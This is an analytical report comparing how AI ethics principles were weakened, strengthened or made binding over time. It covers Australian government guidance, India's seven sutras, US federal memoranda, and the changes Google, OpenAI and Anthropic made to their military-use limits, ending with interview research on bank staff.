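The department softened the verb, whereas the Pentagon strengthened it. Seven of Data61's eight draft principles contained "must", but the official headline text uses only "should". The Pentagon was making promises about its own conduct, while the Australian department was addressing companies and other organisations that it had not decided to regulate. "Must" would have looked odd in a voluntary text, though it had no legal force in the draft either, because Data61 described its principles as only a guide.

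The word "significantly" matters more. If an insurer's software adds $40 a year to a customer's premium, the customer could have challenged the result under the draft. Under the official text, the customer first has to show that $40 is significant. The department lets that threshold depend on the context, so in practice the insurer will usually decide whether the increase meets it.

The "Do no harm" principle was narrower than its name suggests. Its firm rule covered only systems designed to harm or deceive people, which excludes most harmful software. Access Now (2019) headed part of its submission "Unintended Harm is Still Harm". The department removed the "Do no harm" heading rather than widening the principle, and moved parts of the idea into the longer explanations below the headline principles, under which AI should not deceive people or pose "unreasonable" safety risks. The value survived,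 but the prohibition became an expectation that developers can weigh against other aims.

The principle on legal compliance is the easier of the two to drop, because Australian law applies whether or not an ethics text mentions it. Clarke (2019), a privacy and technology consultant, recorded that the 2019 version described the principles as a complement to existing regulation, not a substitute for it. NATO, by contrast, listed lawfulness first, as a reminder of existing law.

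The department also dropped the test of whether a system's benefits exceed its costs. *Ethics Without Teeth* treats that test as the Australian approach when it contrasts Australia with the Montreal Declaration, but the test appears only in the draft.

### What the critics of the draft received

The department received 130 submissions. One came from a group of privacy specialists including Anna Johnston of Salinger Privacy (2019), who argued that the discussion paper misdescribed Australian privacy law. The paper treated consent as the main way to make data use lawful, when it is only one of several exceptions to the legal limits. It also promised to protect "private data", although the law covers all personal information, including facts that are not secret.

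The official wording partly fixes this, because "privacy rights and data protection" covers more than confidentiality. But the department removed the errors in the discussion of privacy law by deleting the whole discussion. Johnston called the result "motherhood statements" and complained that the only suggested method for maintaining privacy was to anonymise data. The department said it had worked through the submissions with experts from business, universities and community groups, but no one who wrote Johnston's submission heard from the department.

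Clarke compared the official principles with 50 he had compiled from earlier documents and found 13 adequately covered, 19 partly covered and 18 missing. The European expert group's guidelines scored 74% on the same scale, against about 40% for the Australian text. Clarke built the scale and had sent the department a critical submission, so the exact scores deserve less weight than the list of gaps. One gap is easy to confirm in the Australian text, which mentions people's need to know that redress is possible but doesn't require anyone to provide it.

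Clarke's copy of the 2019 wording also shows that the transparency principle was later edited. It originally aimed to "ensure people know" when AI significantly affects them, but on the department's page it now aims to let them "understand" this. The page gives the date of its last update but doesn't list changes, so anyone comparing today's version with the draft would wrongly attribute the newer wording to 2019.

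The biggest loss in 2019 was the toolkit Data61 had attached to its principles. It had nine methods, including impact assessments, regular monitoring, internal or external review, and ways for the public to appeal. The new page had no equivalent. The department instead asked companies to try out the principles, and National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI signed up, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*.

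### Ten guardrails and a proposal to enforce them

Many of the missing methods came back five years later, in September 2024, when the department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, a set of ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI. *The 10 guardrails* links the actions under each one to the eight ethics principles, so a company can see what a principle such as accountability requires in practice. The department says it followed international standards, which contain similar methods, so Data61's toolkit may not have influenced the list.

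The guardrails have three of the four parts of an operational commitment. Under them, a company should put a named, competent person with enough resources in charge of each AI system. Before using the system, it should set "specific, objective and verifiable" criteria for each possible harm, test against them, and keep records that an outsider could inspect. The missing part is a consequence for companies that ignore the guardrails, although a company is supposed to tell its staff what will happen to them if they break its policies.

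The department published a second document that month, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), to fill this gap for high-risk uses. The department reported that the "overwhelming view" in an earlier consultation was that voluntary compliance with the eight principles was "no longer enough in high-risk settings". It offered three ways to make guardrails compulsory: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to amend several at once, or passing an Australian AI Act.

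According to an article by lawyers on Mondaq, the compulsory list opened in the same words as the voluntary one. The lists differed at the tenth guardrail, where the voluntary version asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect and the compulsory version would have required organisations to demonstrate and certify compliance. Companies that followed the voluntary list would therefore have done most of the work before the law arrived. That gave them a practical reason to follow it, but only while they expected a law.

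### From ten guardrails to six practices

In October 2025 the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, replaced the guardrails with six "essential practices": decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) comes in a ten-page version for beginners and a 53-page version for specialists. The centre says it condensed the guardrails and removed "redundant language", which implies that it cut nothing of substance.

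That is mostly true of the long version. In it, the National AI Centre says it has kept all the 2024 practices, and a table matches each old item to a new one. Some of the table's references are to items that do not exist, but most of these look like numbering mistakes. For example, the table matches the 2024 item on reviewing complaints to item 2.4.2. There is no item 2.4.2, but the duty is in item 2.3.2.

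Some duties did become vaguer. Under the 2024 text, companies were supposed to set thresholds for each harm, explain in writing why they were adequate and store them in a registry. The 2025 text calls for "clear acceptance criteria". The 2024 text also said that the team that built a system should not lead its audit. The 2025 item on audits omits that rule, although riskier uses still need an independent review. The table presents both changes as straightforward replacements, so readers who rely on it would miss them.

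The long version also adds duties, including one for developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it, and has a new part on how to shut down a system that people have come to depend on.

| Duty | Guardrails, 2024 | Long version, 2025 | Short version, 2025 |
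|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person accountable for each system | Core action | Core action | "Next step" |
| Set a pass mark before testing | Written thresholds for each harm | "Clear acceptance criteria" | Decide how to test |
| Get an independent check | Independent audit team if the risk warrants an audit | Independent review of riskier uses | "Consider" it |
| Let people challenge decisions | Core action | Core action | First step |

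The short version cuts much more. It lists 30 actions, 13 for "getting started" and 17 as "next steps". The next steps include making someone accountable for each system and trying to break a system before others do. In 2024 an organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails to meet the standard in full. Under the short guidance, organisations need not do everything at once, and the remaining actions have no deadline. A firm could stop after the first 13 actions and still say it follows government guidance.

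The case for making guidance this simple is reasonable. The centre cites a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had adopted the relevant practices. In the centre's consultations, technical experts and professionals who were further ahead with AI valued the detailed standard, while most industry participants wanted simpler guidance, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. A café owner who uses a chatbot for bookings will probably never read 53 pages, and 13 actions that people take protect the public better than a long list they ignore. The survey cannot show whether length was the obstacle, since firms may also have held back because nobody was checking.

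The Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body, wrote the short version with the centre, according to its *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) reports that the institute's chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, had sat on the expert group that led work on the compulsory guardrails. He was therefore connected to both the strictest and the gentlest Australian texts, which suggests that the change came more from the government's aims than from a change of experts.

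### The end of the compulsory version

Under the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government would rely on existing laws for the time being and would not impose the guardrails, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a guide by the law firm MinterEllison, adds that there would be no separate AI Act. The plan also relies on a new A$30 million AI Safety Institute to monitor and test systems.

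Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the government's decision to set aside mandatory guardrails "a major reversal". Kimberlee Weatherall had a stake in the decision because she had served on the expert group that proposed them. But the description is fair, because a year earlier the government had reported that voluntary principles were not enough. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes a pause, which would allow a later minister to revive the guardrails.

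Competition is the most likely explanation. One stated aim of the plan is to attract AI investors to Australia. The government had justified its 2024 proposal partly by pointing to the EU, Canada and Britain, which had passed or were planning AI laws. By December 2025 Canada's bill had lapsed, Britain had not introduced one, and the European Commission had proposed delaying its own rules. This gave the Australian government more reason to worry about being stricter than its rivals, although only cabinet papers could show how much this mattered.

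The plan left the values and the wording of the guardrails unchanged but removed the prospect of a penalty, a change that comparing the texts does not reveal.

On the day the plan came out, the department also updated its page on the eight ethics principles. The introduction now describes the principles in the past tense, as having "guided" businesses and governments, and says the October guidance "evolves" them. None of the six practices has fairness, privacy or human rights as its heading, although the long version deals with all three. But the APS Academy's *AI Ethics Principles*, a training page for government staff updated in July 2026, still lists all eight principles, and the Department of Finance still arranges its advice on governments' own use of AI under them.

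### India's seven sutras

India's government took its AI principles from a committee writing for banks. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, set up an expert committee on the responsible use of AI in finance. The committee reported in August 2025 with seven principles it called "sutras", a Sanskrit word for short guiding statements. In November the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published national AI governance guidelines with the same seven headings in the same order, and credited the committee.

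The adoption is nearly word for word in the headings but not in the text beneath them.

| Sutra | Reserve Bank committee | National guidelines | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | Nobody may compromise trust | Innovation and adoption will stall without trust | Weaker |
| People first | AI should defer to human judgment and citizens' interests | Human-centred design, oversight and empowerment | Weaker |
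| Innovation over restraint | Responsible innovation comes before caution, other things being equal | The same | None |
| Fairness and equity | Outcomes should be fair and free of discrimination | Promote inclusive development and avoid discrimination | Ambiguous |
| Accountability | The organisation using the AI is responsible | Responsibility should be clearly allocated | Ambiguous |
| Understandable by design | The organisation using the AI should understand its results | Users and regulators should understand the explanations | Stronger |
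| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Secure, resilient and energy-efficient systems | Robust systems that withstand shocks and are environmentally sustainable | Ambiguous |

The accountability sutra changed most in moving from finance to the whole economy. Under the committee's version, a bank is responsible if its software wrongly refuses a loan, whoever built the software. This is easy to apply to banks because they have boards and licences. In other fields, the organisation using the AI may be a village school or a two-person clinic that cannot inspect the product it bought. The ministry's version assigns responsibility according to each party's role and the risk involved. That is fairer to the clinic, but a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis no longer knows immediately whom to hold responsible.

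The larger change was in who could enforce the sutras. The committee also made 26 recommendations, including that banks' boards approve an AI policy and that banks report AI incidents. It could only recommend, but it was advising a regulator that can inspect and punish banks. No single body has that power over schools, farms, hospitals and shops. The ministry's guidelines rely on existing laws, sector regulators and voluntary measures, and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. Diane Stone's observation that norms travel more easily than institutions fits this case closely, since the sutras entered the national text within three months but without a single regulator to enforce them.

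Shared experts help explain the speed. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sat on the Reserve Bank's committee and chaired the one that drafted the national guidelines. The lawyer Rahul Matthan also served on both. Miotto had to infer from a network of contacts that experts carried principles between institutions, but India's national guidelines acknowledge the Reserve Bank committee's text, and some of the same people signed both.

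Before either of these texts, in January 2025, another government committee proposed eight principles for public comment, including "privacy and security" and "human-centred values and 'do no harm'". But neither privacy nor harm has its own sutra. India passed a data protection law in 2023, so people's privacy rights do not depend on the sutras. At the launch of the final guidelines, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, still summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm".

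### How American principles became instructions

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It had five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Each addressed the public directly, as in "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." The office could not make the principles binding and stated that the document was not government policy.

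The Blueprint became official policy for agencies in two steps. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices for federal AI, and named the Blueprint as one of their sources. The budget office issued the practices in a memorandum in March 2024. They applied to any AI that was a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, such as software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

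President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in April the budget office replaced the memorandum with one that lists seven minimum practices.

| Subject | Blueprint, 2022 | Memorandum, 2024 | Memorandum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | "You should" be able to expect it | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Independent check | Recommended | Required as a separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
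| Discrimination | Equity assessments before and during use | Agencies test for unequal effects and reduce them | No separate practice, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Telling people that AI counted against them | Recommended | Required | No separate practice |
| Human review and appeal | Recommended | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Recommended where appropriate | Required where practicable | Omitted |
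| Data privacy | One of the five principles | No separate practice | No separate practice |
| Penalty for the agency | None | Stop using the system | Stop using the system |

The first rewrite strengthened the text considerably. The 2022 Blueprint said people should be able to expect testing. The 2024 version required a named official in each agency to make sure testing happened, and an agency that didn't test its software could have to stop using it. The same rewrite, made under the administration that had written the Blueprint, dropped data privacy as a separate principle. Agencies already had duties under the Privacy Act of 1974, so the administration may have dropped it to avoid repeating a law rather than because it valued privacy less.

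The second rewrite is harder to judge because it changed labels and duties together. It replaced "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with "high-impact" AI, which changed little by itself, but it also removed the word "equity" and the duties attached to it. Suppose an agency's software rejects 30% of claims from deaf applicants and 15% of comparable claims from everyone else. The 2024 memorandum required the agency to look for that gap and reduce it. Under the 2025 memorandum, a deaf applicant can still ask a person to review the refusal, and the agency must still consider civil rights, but it has no separate duty to compare the two rates. An applicant appealing alone will rarely discover that the software rejects deaf applicants more often.

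Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a public inventory of how they use AI, testing, monitoring, trained staff and human oversight. They must also still stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices. They had a year to comply, until April 2026.

The duties that survived tended to have support from outside the Biden administration. Congress required the inventories in a 2022 law, and Trump's executive order of December 2020 had already told agencies to monitor their AI and keep it accurate and reliable. The equity assessments and the right to opt out came from the Blueprint, which had no backing from Congress. Human appeals also survived, though neither the 2020 order nor the inventory law required them. Officials may have kept them because they are popular, or because agencies that deny people benefits generally have to offer an appeal anyway.

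The administration kept the language of bias but changed its meaning. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles", which it defines as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier can meet both principles without checking whether its model treats deaf and hearing applicants alike.

### Why headings are a poor guide to what was lost

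Judged by the topics they cover, India's two sets of sutras are the same, Australia replaced two headings with two others in 2019, and the United States lost a major topic, equity, in 2025. Ranking the rewrites by what they require people to do gives a different order. The 2025 American memorandum has moved furthest from the usual vocabulary of AI ethics, but it is the only one of the three current texts under which an agency can lose its AI system for not complying. Australia's guidance covers more subjects in greater detail, but companies do not have to follow it.

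## How companies changed their own AI principles

A company that publishes AI principles writes them, adopts them and is bound by them. Its staff usually draft in private, so outsiders cannot compare the result with an adviser's text, as they can for the Pentagon or Australia. They can only compare an old version with a newer one, if they can still find the old one. When Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) relied on a copy saved five days earlier by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots.

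Advisers also have less power over a company than over a ministry. Federal law required the Defense Innovation Board to meet in public, so officials who cut its wording could expect questions. Experts who advise a company work on whatever terms its executives offer. Executives can change the principles on the company's website without a vote, a consultation or a list of changes. A company that deletes a promise before acting against it faces much less risk from the Federal Trade Commission than one that breaks the promise while it is still published.

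### Google's list of things it would not build

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the company's AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Days earlier, according to ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout*, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, had told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

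Seven of the principles were objectives of the usual kind, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. The unusual part of Google's text was a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". It had four items:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
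- technologies whose purpose breaks widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google kept the power to decide what these items meant. Project Maven's software labelled objects in video, and it is debatable whether that "directly" helps to injure anyone. The item on surveillance did not say which norms it meant. Still, a journalist who found a contract to build a guided missile could have proved a breach of the second item, whereas most principles published that year were too vague for a critic to prove a breach. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the text, and that the company would keep working with the military on work such as search and rescue.

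The principles seem to have influenced at least one large decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew its bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that organisations will report figures like this one, whether or not the training changes any product. The withdrawn bid is better evidence of the principles' influence because it could have cost Google revenue.

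### An advisory council that never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people, including Luciano Floridi, to advise it on difficult questions about AI. The council was to meet four times that year.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her public positions on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

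The council could only have given advice, and it left no drafts or votes of its own. Google's employees had more influence than any outside expert in both 2018 and 2019 because the company needed them to stay. Their influence depended on how scarce their skills were and how many of them agreed, and Google's principles mentioned neither factor.

### What the 2025 revision removed

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions in its AI principles with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table uses the same labels as the earlier comparisons.

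| Subject | Principles of 2018 | Principles of 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | Omitted | Weaker |
| Surveillance | None that violates "internationally accepted norms" | Omitted | Weaker |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose breaks their principles | Oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" them | Weaker |
| Overall harm | None likely to cause it, and benefits must substantially outweigh any material risk | Likely benefits must substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Ambiguous |
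| Answering to people | Opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal | Feedback | Weaker |
| Testing | Monitoring after release "in appropriate cases" | "Rigorous" testing and monitoring | Stronger |
| Intellectual property | No rule | Respect for it | Stronger |

Google's 2018 principles ruled out building software that steers an air force's bomb towards a vehicle, whatever the benefits. Under the 2025 principles, Google can weigh the benefits against the risks, add human oversight and accept the work. A critic would have to show that Google had weighed the benefits and risks badly, using information that only Google and the air force hold.

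James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. One reason they gave was that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). That is a reason to update the principles, but more powerful technology could equally justify stricter rules. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead it. This is a serious argument for working with democratic armed forces, which may otherwise have to buy worse systems. It does not explain why Google dropped the item on surveillance, which excluded only surveillance that breaks international norms.

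Critics objected to the changes and to the company's failure to acknowledge them. In a letter, Senator Markey's office complained that the blog post never mentioned the deletions and that the closest it came was a vague promise to "pursue AI responsibly". When AFP asked about the missing pledges, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to a second report in Fortune (2025). Fortune also noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

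The timing suggests that Google was rewriting its principles for a new audience, but the company had started returning to military work long before. Since December 2022 it has shared a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Such work did not necessarily break the 2018 list, but it made the list awkward to keep. Google changed its principles to fit its business rather than the reverse, which made the two more consistent but committed the company to less.

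### OpenAI's two missing words

OpenAI's limit on military work was in its usage policy, which sets rules for customers. Until January 2024, the policy banned "military and warfare" uses and weapons development. On 10 January, OpenAI removed the ban on military and warfare uses but kept the ban on weapons development and a general rule against using its products to harm people.

OpenAI explained that it wanted universal rules that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work, such as tools for cyber defence, fitted its mission. The old wording could rule out harmless uses, such as an army clerk summarising an invoice with ChatGPT. But it was easier to check, because a journalist needed to know only who the customer was. Under the newer rule, the journalist also has to find out what the customer did with the product and whether that counts as harm.

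OpenAI soon took on military work. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on countering drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But as OpenAI described the terms, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, including the weapons directive that was due for revision in September. If it loosened that policy, the limit would loosen too, without any change to the agreement's wording.

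### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also relaxed its terms for the military. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed work that Anthropic restricted for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited only a few uses, including "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

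In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept the term "for all lawful uses", which Secretary Hegseth later ordered into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These did not cover surveillance of foreigners or weapons that a person controls.

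| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and threatens to label it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude |
| 26 February | Chief executive Dario Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
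| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules the measures before it unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
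| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers never anticipated, so requiring surveillance to be lawful no longer protects them enough.

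The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees, not private companies, decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and described the company as increasingly hostile in the press. He later said Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to a limit, which a commander under attack could hardly accept. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, defended the designation on similar grounds, pointing to the uncertainty when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

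These arguments are good reasons to choose another supplier, which the California judge, Rita Lin, agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a danger. Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

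The Washington judges reviewed the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems posed a risk the law covers. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. They deferred to the Secretary much more than Lin had.

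Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, while the California ruling went against the wider bans covering civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the administration was divided over the company. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public lists the Pentagon among its risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

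The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree, but based this forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

### Why a costly limit is better evidence

A company's published value and a limit in its contracts can use the same words but give different evidence of what the company cares about. Mittelstadt complained that developers give up nothing by signing a code of ethics. A company that turns down a customer to keep a contractual limit does give something up, which a company that did not care about the limit would be less likely to do. Economists call this a costly signal.

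Contracts also leave a better record. In the Anthropic case, the two sides exchanged draft clauses for three months, and each had a reason to find out exactly what the words allowed. Neither could change the terms alone, whereas Google could quickly delete its list on its own.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 promised to pause training more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the same month as its dispute with the Pentagon, the company dropped its promise to do so unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, cited competitors' progress as a reason. The same executives had kept a limit in a contract under threat but relaxed a published one that no customer was asking them to change, so neither decision alone shows how firmly the company keeps its commitments.

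The cost of the refusal is harder to establish. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could remove 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It made that forecast while seeking an injunction, which then prevented much of the damage. The refusal also won it admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. A company could accept a loss in one market because it expected to gain in another, although Anthropic could not have counted on a gain that large.

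If the government was punishing Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin's findings suggest, then the limits themselves lost Anthropic only the Pentagon contract, and the other consequences came from arguing in public. The "very close" email also leaves open whether Anthropic would have signed a softer version of the limits if the talks had continued.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A breach could end the contract, but nobody outside the Pentagon could check for one. The refusal is good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted, but it does little to show that the limits protected anyone.

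### Competition between suppliers

All three companies loosened their military terms between 2024 and 2026, which could be a sign of competition. Only Google gave competition as a reason, and it mainly meant competition between countries. OpenAI said its reason was clarity. Google's and OpenAI's edits could also have had a common cause, such as the war in Ukraine, which persuaded many people in the technology industry that democracies needed better weapons.

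The Anthropic dispute shows the mechanism more directly. Hegseth told the company's representatives that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the break. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). When similar products are available, a limit that only one supplier insists on mostly changes who gets the sale. Companies can avoid this by agreeing on a common limit, or a legislature can impose one on all of them.

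Losing a $200 million contract to a rival is an ordinary commercial risk, but Hegseth then ordered military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. This was coercion, because it used the state's power over other companies to punish Anthropic. CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the Washington ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply-chain risk. A company that has watched this may drop a limit before anyone asks it to, and readers could not learn why from any edit to its published text.

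Employees had less influence than in 2018. Acting in their personal capacities, staff at OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic while the Pentagon was arranging for their employers' models to take over the work.

### Why three companies cannot stand for an industry

These three cases are well known because something dramatic happened in each. Famous cases include many reversals and confrontations because reporters rarely write about a company that quietly keeps its principles, and don't often notice a small company that quietly deletes them. The three cases can show how company principles come to change, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often it happens.

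Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from most companies that publish principles because they sell general-purpose models to a military customer with enormous buying power and, in this instance, the ability to punish them. A firm that makes software for screening job applicants must satisfy employers and comply with discrimination law. Competition might make such a firm stricter if employers prefer a supplier whose product will not get them sued.

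A better study would use companies chosen before anyone knew what would happen to their principles. It could start with the company documents in Schiff and colleagues' collection. A researcher could retrieve every archived version of each page, classify the edits in the same way as those to the Pentagon's text, and compare companies that gained or lost a major customer with those that did not. Published scores of companies' voluntary commitments cover more than three companies, but a score from one year does not show what a company has deleted since the year before.

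Contracts would remain the hardest part to study because companies seldom publish them. The details of Anthropic's two limits became public through a lawsuit. Other suppliers may have insisted on similar terms, or given them up during negotiations, without the public knowing.

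## Interviews and experiments on whether principles change behaviour

Contracts and published texts record what an organisation has promised, but not whether its staff build AI differently as a result. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking the staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how people explain their work, but much less about what those people would have done without the principles.

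### What bank employees thought principles need

Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* summarises a study by a researcher named Kelley, who interviewed 49 people working with AI at 24 banks in 11 countries between December 2019 and July 2020. The interviewees ranged from junior data scientists to executives, and almost half were in Canada. Kelley chose organisations that already had AI principles.

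Kelley started with seven conditions that earlier research had linked to successful business codes, the general rules of conduct that companies give all their employees. Answers to an open question at the end of each interview added four more, the last four in the table. The table compares all eleven with the Pentagon's five principles and with later rules, guidance and proposals that go further than a list of principles.

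| Condition | In the Pentagon's principles? | An example from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with staff | No | Australia's 2024 guardrails: tell staff what happens if they break company policy |
| Management support | No | The Deputy Secretary's 2021 memorandum to the Pentagon |
| Training | Indirectly: staff must understand the AI | Trained staff in US civilian agencies |
| An ethics officer or panel | No | A chief AI officer in each US agency |
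| A way to report concerns | No | A proposal that Indian banks report AI incidents |
| Enforcement | Partly: methods must be auditable | US agencies must stop using systems that break the rules |
| Measurement | No | Australia's 2024 guardrails: written thresholds for each harm |
| Technical processes, such as checklists | Partly: testing | Impact assessments in US agencies |
| Technical infrastructure, such as a list of all AI projects | No | Public inventories in US agencies |
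| A central AI team | No | One Pentagon centre to coordinate the work |
| People from several disciplines | No | The Pentagon's working council of many offices |

The Pentagon's principles touch on only three of the eleven conditions. Short principle sets mostly describe what AI should be like, while Kelley's conditions are about how to run the organisation that uses it. An authority can reasonably put the organisational details in a separate document, as long as it writes one.

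Enforcement and measurement were also weak in the banks. About a quarter of them used audits to check whether staff followed the principles. Only three interviewees said their organisation measured compliance, and most of their examples were counts of activity, such as how many people had completed training. No interviewee knew of a reward for following the principles. About two-thirds thought the bank could punish a deliberate breach as it would any other misconduct, but about half expected an accidental one to lead to an investigation with no direct penalty. Biased software is usually an accident, so penalties would not cover the most likely kind of breach.

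Kelley called a condition "important" if more than half of the interviewees discussed it, and enforcement and measurement did not meet that threshold. This probably reflects the banks' experience more than the value of audits, because staff at a bank that has never audited its AI cannot know whether audits would help. Earlier research on business codes found that audits reduce unethical behaviour.

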